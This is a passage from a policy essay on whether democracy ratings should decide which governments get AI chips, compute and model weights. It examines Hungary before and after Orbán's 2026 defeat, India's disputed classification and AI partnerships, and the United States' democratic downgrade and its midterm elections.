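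Matching photographs afterwards is harder to judge, because the Act treats it as a high-risk use, which is legal under conditions. One condition rules out untargeted use without a link to a criminal offence, and attending a banned march is only a petty offence in Hungary. But the rules for high-risk systems take effect later than the prohibitions. Digital rights groups argued that the Hungarian system was fast enough to count as real-time anyway, because the Act's definition includes short delays to stop police from avoiding the ban by waiting briefly. The system's legality therefore depends largely on how fast it matches photographs, which marchers cannot check.

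Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with the mayor's support, and organisers put attendance at more than 100,000. Police later said they would not take action against participants. The threat of identification evidently did not keep people at home, although a smaller march in a provincial town might have been easier to deter.

This is the clearest example of AI-assisted repression in Hungary, and chip controls have almost no bearing on it. Comparing photographs with a national database takes very little compute by the standards of modern AI, and the police already had the database. The AI Act was more relevant because it regulates how AI is used, whatever the country's regime.

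### Huawei and Chinese police

Orbán's governments also built closer ties with China than most of their allies wanted. They declined to exclude Huawei from Hungary's 5G networks, and the company has a large logistics centre there that supplies customers across Europe and beyond. In February 2024 the two governments signed a security agreement that allows Chinese police to join patrols in Hungary, officially to help Chinese tourists and residents.

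For a chip supplier, Hungary's ties to China are probably a bigger worry than its unfair elections. No known diversion case centres on Hungary, but a government that invites Chinese police in may be reluctant to investigate a Chinese company on Washington's behalf. The headquarters test in the American rules deals with part of the problem, because it covers Chinese-owned companies in Budapest.

### Capped by Washington, included by Brussels

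The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule capped Hungary, as a middle-tier country, at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. Most EU members got the same cap, so it is not evidence that the administration was judging Orbán.

The cap would hardly have mattered, because Hungary has little compute. Its national supercomputer, Komondor, opened in Debrecen in 2023 with a few hundred older Nvidia chips, roughly equivalent to 100 H100s, out of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in the world. Hungary's own chips will not affect the balance of power in AI, so the case matters as a matter of principle.

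The EU has included Hungary in its shared computing programmes on the same terms as other members. Hungary belongs to EuroHPC, through which the Union and participating states jointly buy supercomputers and give researchers time on them. EuroHPC chose Hungary in 2022 as the site of a larger machine, and in 2025 for one of its AI Factory "antennas", which give local researchers and companies remote access to powerful systems elsewhere in Europe.

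In November 2025 the European Parliament repeated its description of Hungary as a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy", as ODIHR notes. In 2022, EU governments had suspended part of the country's funding over rule-of-law concerns. They also stopped new EU grants to the trusts that Orbán's government had put in charge of most universities.

In 2023 the European Commission cleared the release of about €10.2 billion to Hungary after deciding that the country had met its conditions on judicial independence. The European Parliament challenged that decision in court. Funding conditions can evidently get a government to change its laws, but the institutions that set them may disagree about whether the change is real.

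The EU put pressure on Hungary by targeting funds and named institutions, but it did not remove the country from the computing programme. This is defensible for shared supercomputers, because the operator can see who is using the machine and close an account. It would be much harder to defend if membership entitled a government to model weights.

### Orbán loses

On 12 April 2026 Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party on a record turnout of nearly 80%. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives Tisza 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz and its ally won 38.6% and 52 seats. The electoral system, which Political Capital calls heavily distorting, gave Tisza the magnified lead that Fidesz had intended for itself.

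Many people had wondered whether Orbán would accept defeat. He congratulated Magyar early on election night, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and power changed hands peacefully.

The Hungarian government's election defeat and departure from office count against any description of the country that made it sound like Russia. Orbán's supporters could reasonably ask whether Hungary had been a democracy all along, and whether V-Dem and the European Parliament had exaggerated. But the result does not show that the contest was fair, because Fidesz had the same advantages whether it won or lost. *Hungary’s parliamentary elections*, from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), takes this view, concluding that citizens "broke through a captured system". RevDem's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) concludes that such regimes can be more vulnerable than they appear.

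Levitsky and Way's category of competitive authoritarianism fits this case well because it allows for incumbents who lose. The democracy-autocracy label fits less well because it groups Hungary with Saudi Arabia, where no election could have removed the ruler.

A supplier should still not count on democracy recovering. Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70% of the declines in democracy in recent decades were later reversed, but that most reversals happen around the end of the first electoral cycle. Orbán won three more elections after 2010 before he lost one, and his sixteen years in power were far longer than the useful life of an AI chip.

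What suppliers sell to such a government also matters more because it can lose an election. Hungary's opposition won because it could organise, hold rallies and reach voters online. A system that let the security services map the opposition's supporters and donors might have removed the one check on the government that still worked. In a closed autocracy, the same system could do great harm to individuals but would be less likely to determine who governs.

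### Labels that lag

V-Dem published its 2026 report in March, a month before the election, using data up to the end of 2025. An official who consulted it in early December 2026, almost seven months after Magyar took office, would have found Hungary classified as an electoral autocracy. In late November, Freedom House's *Hungary* still described the Fidesz government in the present tense and gave April 2022 as the date of the last election.

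In next year's edition, V-Dem's experts will score the 2026 election, which took place under Orbán's rules. If they mark it down for the reasons ODIHR gave, that judgement will normally remain in Hungary's score until the next parliamentary election, due in 2030. Other components, such as freedom of expression, can improve every year, but V-Dem could still classify Hungary as an electoral autocracy for some time under a government that voters chose freely and that is dismantling the old system.

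The label was also slow to reflect Hungary's decline, in this case because it changes only when a country crosses a threshold. V-Dem recorded the decline year by year, but Hungary did not cross into autocracy until 2018, eight years after Orbán took office. By then his party had rewritten the constitution and filled the Constitutional Court. A supplier that followed the scores would have had several years' warning that the label alone did not provide. Publishing the data faster would help with the delay in 2026, but not with a delay caused by the threshold.

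### What the new government has changed

The first major reversal concerned the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to target journalists, academics and civil society groups that received foreign money, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). Parliament removed the office from the constitution on 15 June and voted 135 to 44 to abolish it on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026).

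In October, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*, 2026). The authorities had used these provisions to outlaw Pride events (Arcuri, *Hungary scraps Viktor Orban’s anti-LGBTQ+ laws*, 2026), so police have now lost their main legal ground for banning the march. But the power to use facial recognition to identify people for petty offences comes from separate legislation on facial images, so changing the child protection law does not end it. Unless parliament also repeals that power, a later government would need only a new reason to ban an assembly before using facial recognition on those who attend.

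Magyar's government has so far revealed more about secret surveillance than it has reformed. On 4 December Magyar announced that an internal review had found that the security services had served political ends under Orbán, and said they would have to be rebuilt (Mediapool's *Орбан е използвал разузнавателните служби за политически цели* (2026)). Enikos' *Ουγγαρία* (2026) reports that the alleged targets included opponents, critics, businesspeople and Magyar's own family. Magyar asked parliament to declassify the findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot verify the government's claims about its defeated rivals.

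The underlying surveillance law matters more than who broke it. In July, Hüttl and Máté Szabó (2026) called for a debate on legal safeguards against the political use of surveillance in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik*. They describe the lack of such safeguards as an old debt from the transition to democracy, so the gap predates Orbán and will not disappear just because he has gone.

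Hungary is joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates the misuse of EU money and can prosecute it in national courts. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, also describes a new agency to recover stolen public assets, and judges the government's first four months good overall, with some stumbles. But Constitutional Court judges serve 12-year terms, so the judges Fidesz chose would ordinarily stay for years. Magyar can wait for them to leave, or use his two-thirds majority to change the rules, as Orbán did. Changing the rules would be quicker, but it would confirm that every new majority may rebuild the court to suit itself.

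It is less clear how much will change with China. Népszava's *Taking Stock* (2026) finds that Hungary has returned to the West but needs to take further steps, and its account of Orbán's drift from the West focuses on Russia. Ties with China may be harder to undo. A government can cancel Chinese police patrols with a letter, but replacing Huawei equipment costs money, and Chinese battery and car factories employ Hungarian voters.

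### Access under the old label

Hungarian-owned buyers needed no licence under American chip rules when Orbán was in power and still need none, so the United States did not have to decide whether to change their access after the election. A supplier applying a strict democracy test would have had to decide. If it had refused Hungary as an electoral autocracy, V-Dem's data would give it no grounds to reconsider before the spring of 2027, and perhaps not even then. Waiting for those grounds would penalise a new government during the months when outside support might help it most.

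Reopening access as soon as the government loses an election would also be a mistake. Carothers compares Hungary with Poland, Senegal and Zambia, where voters also removed governments that had weakened democracy. By the end of 2025, V-Dem classed Poland as an improving democracy, Senegal as a declining one and Zambia as an electoral autocracy in the grey zone. A supplier could instead respond to particular changes as they happen. A law requiring judges to approve surveillance would be a good reason to relax limits on tools the security services could use, and new rules on Chinese contractors would be a reason to relax limits on chips.

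Access already granted is a harder problem because it passes to the next government. Magyar's government has inherited the facial image database and whatever spyware Orbán's agencies still had. Fidesz won 38.6% of the vote in its worst year since 2010, so its return in 2030 is quite possible. It would then inherit everything suppliers had sold to Magyar's government. Suppliers can suspend a cloud account or refuse to renew a licence, particularly if the contract provides for a review after a change of government. But because they cannot recover model weights, they would need to be comfortable with Hungary's next government as well as its present one before handing them over.

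## India: a disputed label and a sought-after partner

Hungary's voters removed their government, which settled part of the argument about that country. The argument about India is unresolved, and much more depends on it because India has 1.4 billion people and a vast supply of software engineers. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017, according to the Indian news site The Wire (2025), and Freedom House moved it from Free to Partly Free in 2021. American and Indian leaders still call it the world's largest democracy. When India joined an American-led technology group in February 2026, Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) placed it among "trusted democratic partners".

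### Real elections, uneven conditions

The best evidence for calling India a democracy is its elections. Freedom House gives 4 out of 4 to the elections that chose the prime minister and parliament. In 2024 Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won 240 of 543 seats, down from 303 in 2019, and lost its majority. Modi stayed in office only because allied parties brought the coalition to 293 seats. Orbán never had to rely on allies for a majority between 2010 and 2026. Parties also regularly replace each other in India's state governments, and some states have more people than any country in the European Union.

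The case against calling India a democracy concerns the conditions surrounding its elections. Between 2014 and 2024, the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial crime agency, investigated 121 political leaders, 115 of whom belonged to opposition parties. Twenty-five opposition politicians accused of corruption later joined the BJP, and 23 of them had their cases dropped or resolved in their favour. The agency brought 193 cases against politicians in a decade and won two convictions, which suggests that investigation itself often serves as punishment. It arrested Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, weeks before the 2024 election.

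Freedom House also describes harassment of journalists, loyalist appointments at universities and a law that authorities use to cut off foreign money to charities that criticize the government. Muslims were about 14% of the population at the last census but hold about 4% of the seats in the lower house. Officials in several states have demolished the homes of Muslims accused of rioting, and some kept doing so after the Supreme Court ruled the practice unconstitutional in 2024.

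The newest dispute is about who can vote. Before the 2025 election in the state of Bihar, the Election Commission made voters prove their eligibility again, and its draft roll left out about 6.5 million names. The commission has since extended the exercise to 12 other states and territories. Opposition leaders say the exercise removes their supporters from the rolls, and Rahul Gandhi of the Congress party has repeatedly accused the government of "vote theft", which the government denies (Mathrubhumi, 2026). Since 2023, the prime minister and a minister he chooses have held two of the three votes on who runs the commission.

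The courts' record does not fully fit either account. The Supreme Court struck down a scheme of anonymous political donations that had favoured the BJP, released Kejriwal to campaign, and ordered the Election Commission to publish the names missing from Bihar's voter roll. But Freedom House gives India only 1 out of 4 for due process, partly because new criminal codes let police hold some suspects for up to 90 days without trial. Overall, India looks close to competitive authoritarianism, though the 2024 result suggests that its elections are less tilted than Hungary's were under Orbán.

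### Shutdowns and surveillance

Indian authorities cut off the internet more often than those of almost any other country. The campaign group Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024, one fewer than in Myanmar, which is at war. Officials usually say they want to stop rumours from spreading during riots or cheating during exams. In Kashmir, mobile users went without high-speed internet for 18 months from August 2019. The Supreme Court ruled indefinite shutdowns illegal in January 2020, but the Kashmir restrictions lasted another year. Freedom House scores Indian Kashmir separately, so India's score of 62 out of 100 excludes the region where the government's methods have been harshest.

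Freedom House gives India 50 out of 100 for internet freedom, one point less than a year earlier. India scores lowest on violations of users' rights, with 16 out of 40.

India's nationwide Central Monitoring System is meant to let agencies intercept digital communications in real time without judicial oversight. In 2021, news organisations found that the government had probably targeted more than 300 prominent people with Pegasus spyware. A panel appointed by the Supreme Court examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but could not confirm that it was Pegasus. The panel also reported that the government had not cooperated. This was more scrutiny than a victim in the United Arab Emirates could expect, but much less than Poland carried out after its change of government.

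Police use AI for surveillance too. In March 2020 the home minister told parliament that police had identified more than 1,100 people from footage of riots in Delhi. They had used facial recognition to compare the footage with photographs from voter cards and driving licences. As in Hungary, this required very few chips and relied on a database the state already had.

### What the government says about the indices

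Freedom House downgraded India in March 2021, citing rising violence and discrimination against Muslims and a crackdown on critics (The Week 2021). The Indian government rejected the downgrade as misleading. The information ministry said that parties opposed to Modi had won fair elections and governed many states, and that policing is a state responsibility. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called the raters self-appointed custodians of the world and accused them of hypocrisy.

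Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, made a more careful case in a 2022 working paper. They objected that the scores depend on a few anonymous experts. They also pointed out that the indices put India roughly where it had been during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opposition leaders, censored newspapers and postponed elections.

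V-Dem adjusts for experts who score harshly and checks whether its experts have grown more pessimistic. These steps are a decent response to a general charge of bias, but they can't show that the handful of people who score India have sound judgment. Outsiders can't check this either, because V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret to protect those who could suffer for their answers.

The government's best argument is the comparison with the Emergency. It undermines the categories more than the criticism behind them, because a category as wide as Partly Free can include both India today and India during the Emergency. It is still hard to believe that India, whose ruling party has just lost its majority, is about as undemocratic as it was when the government had postponed the election.

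The point about state elections is a weaker objection to Freedom House's rating, because Freedom House already accepts it. India scores 31 out of 40 for political rights, but its score of 31 out of 60 for civil liberties keeps it out of the Free category. Under Freedom House's conversion table, four more points for civil liberties would make India Free again. Those points could come from fairer trials or a freer press, but also from stronger trade union or property rights.

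V-Dem's test is stricter because its electoral index also counts freedom of expression and association, and India scores well below the cut-off. Much of the dispute is therefore about what democracy means. People who think it means that votes decide who governs will side with the government, while those who think it also requires a free press and an opposition free from harassment will probably side with V-Dem.

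Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) calls it a "fashion" among Western liberal scholars to deny that India is a democracy, and objects to sorting countries into watertight categories. V-Dem's investigators partly agree with the second objection, because they call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary.

### From the chip cap to Pax Silica

The Biden administration's cap of about 50,000 high-end GPUs caused less anger in India than one might expect. An Indian electronics industry association predicted little immediate effect but worried about the cap's effect on large data centres later in the decade. In February 2025, a month after the cap was published, Modi and Trump promised a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. The cap never took effect, and Indian buyers still need no licence for most purchases.

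Relations then worsened over trade. By August 2025 Trump had set a 50% tariff on Indian goods, half of it to punish India for buying Russian oil. He rescinded that half in February 2026 after India agreed to buy oil from the United States and Venezuela instead, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

The trade framework that followed covers AI directly. In the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two governments promise to "significantly increase" trade in GPUs and other data centre goods and to cooperate on export controls. India says it intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. It also agrees to end its own import licensing that delays American computing and telecoms equipment. The statement sets no conditions on surveillance or internet shutdowns.

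Two weeks later India signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. The Wire lists the other signatories as Australia, Britain, Greece, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. V-Dem classes six of these nine as democracies, Singapore as an electoral autocracy, and Qatar and the UAE as closed autocracies. The phrase "trusted democratic partners" in Open's report therefore cannot have described a condition of membership.

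India and the United States also signed an addendum, the AI Opportunity Partnership. *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes promises to align regulation and strengthen chip and energy supply chains. The text quoted by Kerala Kaumudi says AI should rest on "trusted collaboration, economic security, and free enterprise", a list that does not include democracy.

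The partnership soon became less exclusive. By June, 35 nations had signed a joint statement on AI opportunity, according to South Asian Herald (2026). The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, repeats much of the Indian text but refers to "innovation, and fair competition" instead of free enterprise.

India signed the Pax Silica declaration during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began in Britain and the first in the Global South. The summit ended with a declaration and a $200 billion boost for AI, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The American delegation used the summit to promote exports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts "real AI sovereignty" with global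 governance, although countries that accepted the American offer would rely largely on American chips.

On 16 November 2026 India joined the US-led San Francisco Declaration, which covers AI infrastructure, supply chains and technology security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) counts nine other countries in the pact and mentions critical minerals, chip design and energy networks. India's full trade agreement with the United States was still unfinished when American negotiators visited New Delhi from 30 November to 2 December, according to Hindustan Times' *US delegation’s visit focused on advancing negotiations for bilateral trade agreement* (2026).

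### Idle GPUs and American data centres

The government's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of a little over $1 billion. It pays private companies to supply GPUs, then lets start-ups and universities use them cheaply, at ₹65 an hour (about 70 US cents), according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Reports of later additions put the number of GPUs as high as 62,000, but Digital India, a government website, still listed more than 38,000 in November 2026. Even if all 38,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would provide about 0.25% of the world's AI compute.

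Digital India also says that GPUs come mainly from one country. In June, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, had advised countries not to depend too heavily on any single source of technology. India has no obvious way to follow that advice for AI chips.

India has had more trouble finding users for GPUs than obtaining them. By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days, although the 20 model-building proposals the government supports may have separate allocations. An official told the newspaper Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake". In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance.

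It will also probably encourage the suppliers to rent their machines to anyone in the world, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, and the first round alone covered 12,896 H100s. Renting to foreign customers is a sensible way to pay for idle hardware, but it also creates the kind of opening that worries American licensing officials. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, an Indian data centre that supplied a large amount of compute to Chinese companies could trigger a licence requirement. Anyone supplying these Indian companies ought to ask who their foreign customers are, since a democracy index doesn't record that.

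American companies plan to build far more. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion, 1-gigawatt data centre in Visakhapatnam (Aryan, 2026, *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*). At the ratio of chips to power that Just Security used for the Gulf, a site of that size would hold about 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips, nine times the IndiaAI Mission's stock, though Google also uses its own chips. Two months later Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI in India, and Amazon promised $35 billion across all its businesses there by 2030. As in the UAE, American companies may end up operating most of the compute in India.

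### Why Washington wants India

Rivalry with China is the usual explanation for the partnership, but it doesn't explain the timing. Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other on their disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. Washington wants a large Asian counterweight to China, and it had put India in its most favoured export group in 2018. But India was just as much China's rival in August 2025, when Trump doubled the tariff on Indian goods, and in December, when the first countries signed the Pax Silica declaration without it. India was invited in January and signed after the trade framework and the promise on Russian oil.

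Market size explains the companies' behaviour better. ISAS (2026), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, says India's engineers, data and large market make it indispensable to Washington. Google announced its data centre while the 50% tariff was in force, so it evidently expected India's value as a market to outlast the tariff dispute. India has its own reasons to cooperate. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026), it wants an advantage over competing Asian exporters.

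The United States punished India with a tariff for buying Russian oil, but throughout the dispute Indian companies could still buy most AI chips without a licence. That is odd, because some of the evidence about India's ties to Russia concerned computing hardware. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,000 Dell servers, of a type built for AI chips, to Russia. The same month the United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia's war effort.

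India's formal export-control record is better. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three of the four main international export-control groups, and China has opposed its entry to the fourth, which covers nuclear supplies. BIS left India off its November 2026 list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. That may only reflect greater concern at BIS about chips reaching China than about chips reaching Russia, and an Indian company has less reason than a Singaporean one to serve Chinese customers.

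### If India were reclassified tomorrow

If V-Dem reclassified India as an electoral democracy, American exporters would change nothing, because Indian buyers already have the access that the new label would justify. But a supplier that sold only to democracies would have to lift its ban on Indian buyers at once, for the police as well as for hospitals.

Whether it should do so depends on why the class had changed. A new group of experts or a revised model could move India to another class without any change in India, and the supplier would have learned nothing about who can read Indians' messages. If the class had changed because parliament now required a judge's approval for interception, the supplier would have a good reason to relax its limits on some sales, but it could have done so when the law passed, without waiting for V-Dem.

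Freedom House and V-Dem both announced in March 2021 that they had downgraded India. That December, President Biden invited India but not Hungary to his Summit for Democracy, though V-Dem classed both as electoral autocracies. The American chip controls of 2023, by contrast, treated the two countries alike, exempting both Indian and Hungarian buyers.

Defenders of the label can fairly say that the warning wasn't necessarily worthless just because Washington ignored it. A software company that took the downgrade seriously might have asked who authorises interception in India before it sold analysis tools to an intelligence agency, and that would have been a good use of the label. But the question would have been equally good in 2013, when India began to introduce the Central Monitoring System and the main indices still counted it as a democracy.

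A fall to closed autocracy would justify a different response. If an Indian government cancelled the general election due in 2029, it would remove the check that cost Modi his majority, and suppliers would have good reason to stop deliveries and withhold model weights. They would not need to wait for V-Dem's next report, which might be months away.

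## When the supplier's own label changes

V-Dem's downgrade of India made no difference to American exporters. In March 2026 V-Dem also downgraded the United States, which had been a liberal democracy for more than 50 years, to an electoral democracy. The United States would still pass a yes-or-no test for democracy, since an electoral democracy is a democracy. But some political scientists, including the two who defined competitive authoritarianism, think it should now fail.

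### What V-Dem measured

The United States scored 0.79 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. Most of the fall came in 2025, when the score dropped by 24% and the country fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of this size took Orbán more than four years and Modi about ten. The American score is still far above Hungary's 0.32 and India's 0.26.

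Much of the change comes from Congress constraining the executive less. The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The experts' rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2025, President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters.

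The election scores held steady, but the 2025 scores only repeat the experts' judgement of the 2024 vote, which they considered free and fair. The experts assess freedom of expression every year, and its score fell from 0.94 to 0.73 in two years.

In February, Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026) quoted V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, as saying that the United States had already become an electoral autocracy. But the V-Dem report he edited, which came out the next month, classes the country as a democracy.

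### Has the United States crossed the line?

Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) argue in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* that the United States became competitive authoritarian in 2025. Their evidence is mostly about the growing risks of opposing the government. Federal agencies investigated or threatened dozens of Trump's critics, and Trump ordered an investigation of ActBlue, a platform that raises money for Democrats. Large law firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75% of lawsuits against his executive orders in his first term, but only 15% in 2025. Fear is a plausible reason for the drop, though there were also far more lawsuits to staff.

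Levitsky and Way went further in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026), published that October. They scored the United States on the eleven criteria they had applied to 35 other regimes, and found it comparable to Orbán's Hungary and far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. In an interview with Rupar and Benson (2026), *Steve Levitsky on the slide into “competitive authoritarianism”*, Levitsky still calls the United States a "borderline case" on which smart people will disagree.

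Freedom House recorded a much smaller decline than V-Dem. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100 and still rates it Free. The country lost 3 points in 2025, tying with Bulgaria for the largest drop among Free countries, and its score is the lowest since the scale began in 2002. But the loss was less than 4% of its previous score, compared with 24% on V-Dem's liberal democracy index. That index gives great weight to checks on the executive, whereas Freedom House spreads its points over 25 indicators, and there was little reason for many of them to change.

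Other scholars reject the diagnosis. American Affairs' *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* accuses Levitsky and Way of applying their own concept too broadly. It argues that authoritarian governments control vote counting, dominate the media and jail or ban opponents, and that none of this is true of the United States. It also uses Way's idea of "pluralism by default" to argue that the country is too large and decentralised for anyone to capture easily.

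This is a good argument against comparing the United States with Russia, but a weaker one against comparing it with Hungary, where Orbán rarely jailed opponents and votes were mostly counted honestly. The article also dates from June 2025 and responds to an earlier essay, so it could not cover most of the events that Levitsky and colleagues cite.

Two defences in the Michigan Public report are more recent. Kurt Weyland of the University of Texas thinks American democracy is battered but intact, partly because Trump's attempt to redraw congressional districts had gained him little. Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, says Trump is responding to real liberal bias in the press and universities, but that this doesn't justify all of Trump's methods.

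### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first nationwide vote of Trump's second term. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reports that Democrats took both houses of Congress, with at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and about 255 of 435 House seats. Republicans had hoped to gain 15 House seats by redrawing maps in seven states. Democrats were on course to keep at least eight of those seats, and they gained at least four from new maps in California and Utah. On these figures, redistricting gave Republicans a net gain of three seats at most. However, a landslide can make bias in the maps harder to see, and the same maps might matter more in a close year.

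Election day was uneventful. Officials had spent months worrying about federal interference, and courts blocked several of the administration's moves (Huseman, *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*, 2026). In the final week, the Supreme Court refused to set aside 20,000 disputed ballots in California (America 2.0, *Election 2026*, 2026). Trump said he would accept the result, but within a week he questioned whether the vote had been honest (Daily Voice, *Trump Questions If Midterms Were 'Honest,' Revives False Election Fraud Claims*, 2026). Courts and auditors found no irregularities (Crosscheck, *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors*, 2026).

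The administration did not invite observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to the midterms, so one usual source of evidence is missing. The OSCE had watched 12 American federal elections since 2002. Orbán's government, by contrast, let the OSCE's election-monitoring office, ODIHR, observe the election it lost. ODIHR (2026) said the American decision broke a commitment that all member states made in 1990. The White House replied that Americans can oversee their own elections (Heilprin, 2026, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*).

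The result shows that American voters can still remove a governing majority, but it doesn't settle the argument about the regime. Levitsky and Way had written before the vote that a change of power would not prove that democracy had survived intact, because oppositions sometimes win unfair elections. Hungary's experience supports this point, but the same reasoning means that hardly any election result could count against their diagnosis. The size of the incumbent's advantage is better evidence, and in the United States it looks small beside Hungary's in 2014, when Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote.

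V-Dem will not have a verdict until its next report, due in spring 2027. Lindberg called the midterms a "critical test" in a statement from the V-Dem Institute (2026). The new Congress takes its seats in January 2027, so if it restrains the president, the improvement will first appear in the report covering 2027, which V-Dem would normally publish in March 2028.

### The symmetry argument

If Hungary's democratic decline was a reason to limit its access to AI, democratic decline in the United States should also be a reason for some kind of limit. The American case matters far more because the United States has most of the world's AI compute, while Hungary has very little.

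A label that one government applies to others gives no guidance on what to limit or who should impose the limits. The Biden administration's tiers put the United States at the top by definition, so no future democracy score could have moved it.

Two other democracies, Taiwan and the Netherlands, do control essential parts of the supply chain. What either government would have to do about the United States depends on the test it chose:

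- If it supplied only countries that V-Dem classes as liberal democracies, it would have had to cut off American companies in March 2026.
- If it supplied any country that V-Dem classes as a democracy, it would change nothing.
- If it followed Levitsky and Way, it would have to treat the United States as it would have treated Orbán's Hungary.

In practice, strong states apply the democracy-autocracy label to weaker ones. Nobody has seriously proposed a cut-off, and Taiwan could hardly risk one because it depends on American weapons.

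The American case weakens the principle behind the label as well as showing a problem with enforcement. The argument for trusting democracies with AI is that their institutions restrain the government. In 2025 V-Dem's score for one of the main restraints in the United States, the legislature, fell by more than a quarter, yet the country was still a democracy at the end of the year. A supplier that watched only the label would have missed the change most relevant to that argument.

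Amodei partly anticipates this, since he also worries about powerful democracies and wants new safeguards in the United States. His position is more consistent than a strict democracy test, but it leaves open who would judge the most powerful member of his coalition.

### Licensing with a weaker Congress

The president has unusual freedom over export controls because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the normal requirements for public comment and from ordinary judicial review. Courts protected the midterms fairly well, but they have much less say over who gets a chip licence. Congress is therefore the main outside check on BIS, and V-Dem's experts think Congress has weakened more than any other institution.

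The executive used this freedom often in 2026, when it eased chip sales to China, gave the UAE its new terms and restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. It may have had good reasons for each decision. A stronger Congress would have asked for those reasons, though it might still have approved all three decisions.

Because Senator Warren belongs to the minority party, she could call for the commerce secretary to testify about the UAE rule but could not compel him to. From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Changing the law will be much harder, because overriding a veto takes 67 senators if all of them vote. A photograph published by Daily Voice shows a red hat reading "VETO" on Trump's desk two days after the election. The chip controls that members of both parties want to add to the defence bill have a better chance of becoming law.

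American Affairs suggests that state capture is a more useful worry than authoritarianism. It cites Elon Musk's role in the government in early 2025 and expects the American state to become more entangled with the technology industry whoever is in power. The list of companies BIS has approved for the UAE is poor evidence of capture, because BIS added Musk's company xAI more than a year after he left the government, and several of xAI's rivals are also on the list. The concern is still reasonable, because a licensing office could serve a few large companies under either party, and an index that measures elections would not show it.

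### What partners fear

A country that depends on American compute needs to know whether the supply will continue. In a May talk, von Stein (2026) advised American allies to talk as if the United States will back them and plan as if it will not. This advice about alliances in general is hard to follow for AI, because American companies design nearly all the chips.

European governments mostly worry that a president could cut off a service. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but the case became a standard argument for European cloud providers. The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 was a clearer example, because customers in allied democracies lost access overnight.

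The value of Microsoft and Amazon's promise to fight any suspension order in court depends on the government's willingness to obey judges. In a December 2025 discussion reported by Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth noted a rise in the number of lower-court orders that the administration ignored. Chenoweth added that an undemocratic government may find other ways to hurt people who win a case against it. A cloud company with large federal contracts would have to consider that risk before suing.

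The European Commission's response includes a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. European operators could keep these running if an American cloud company had to withdraw. But they will probably need American chips, so a US government that wanted to pressure Europe could still refuse to license the next generation of chips.

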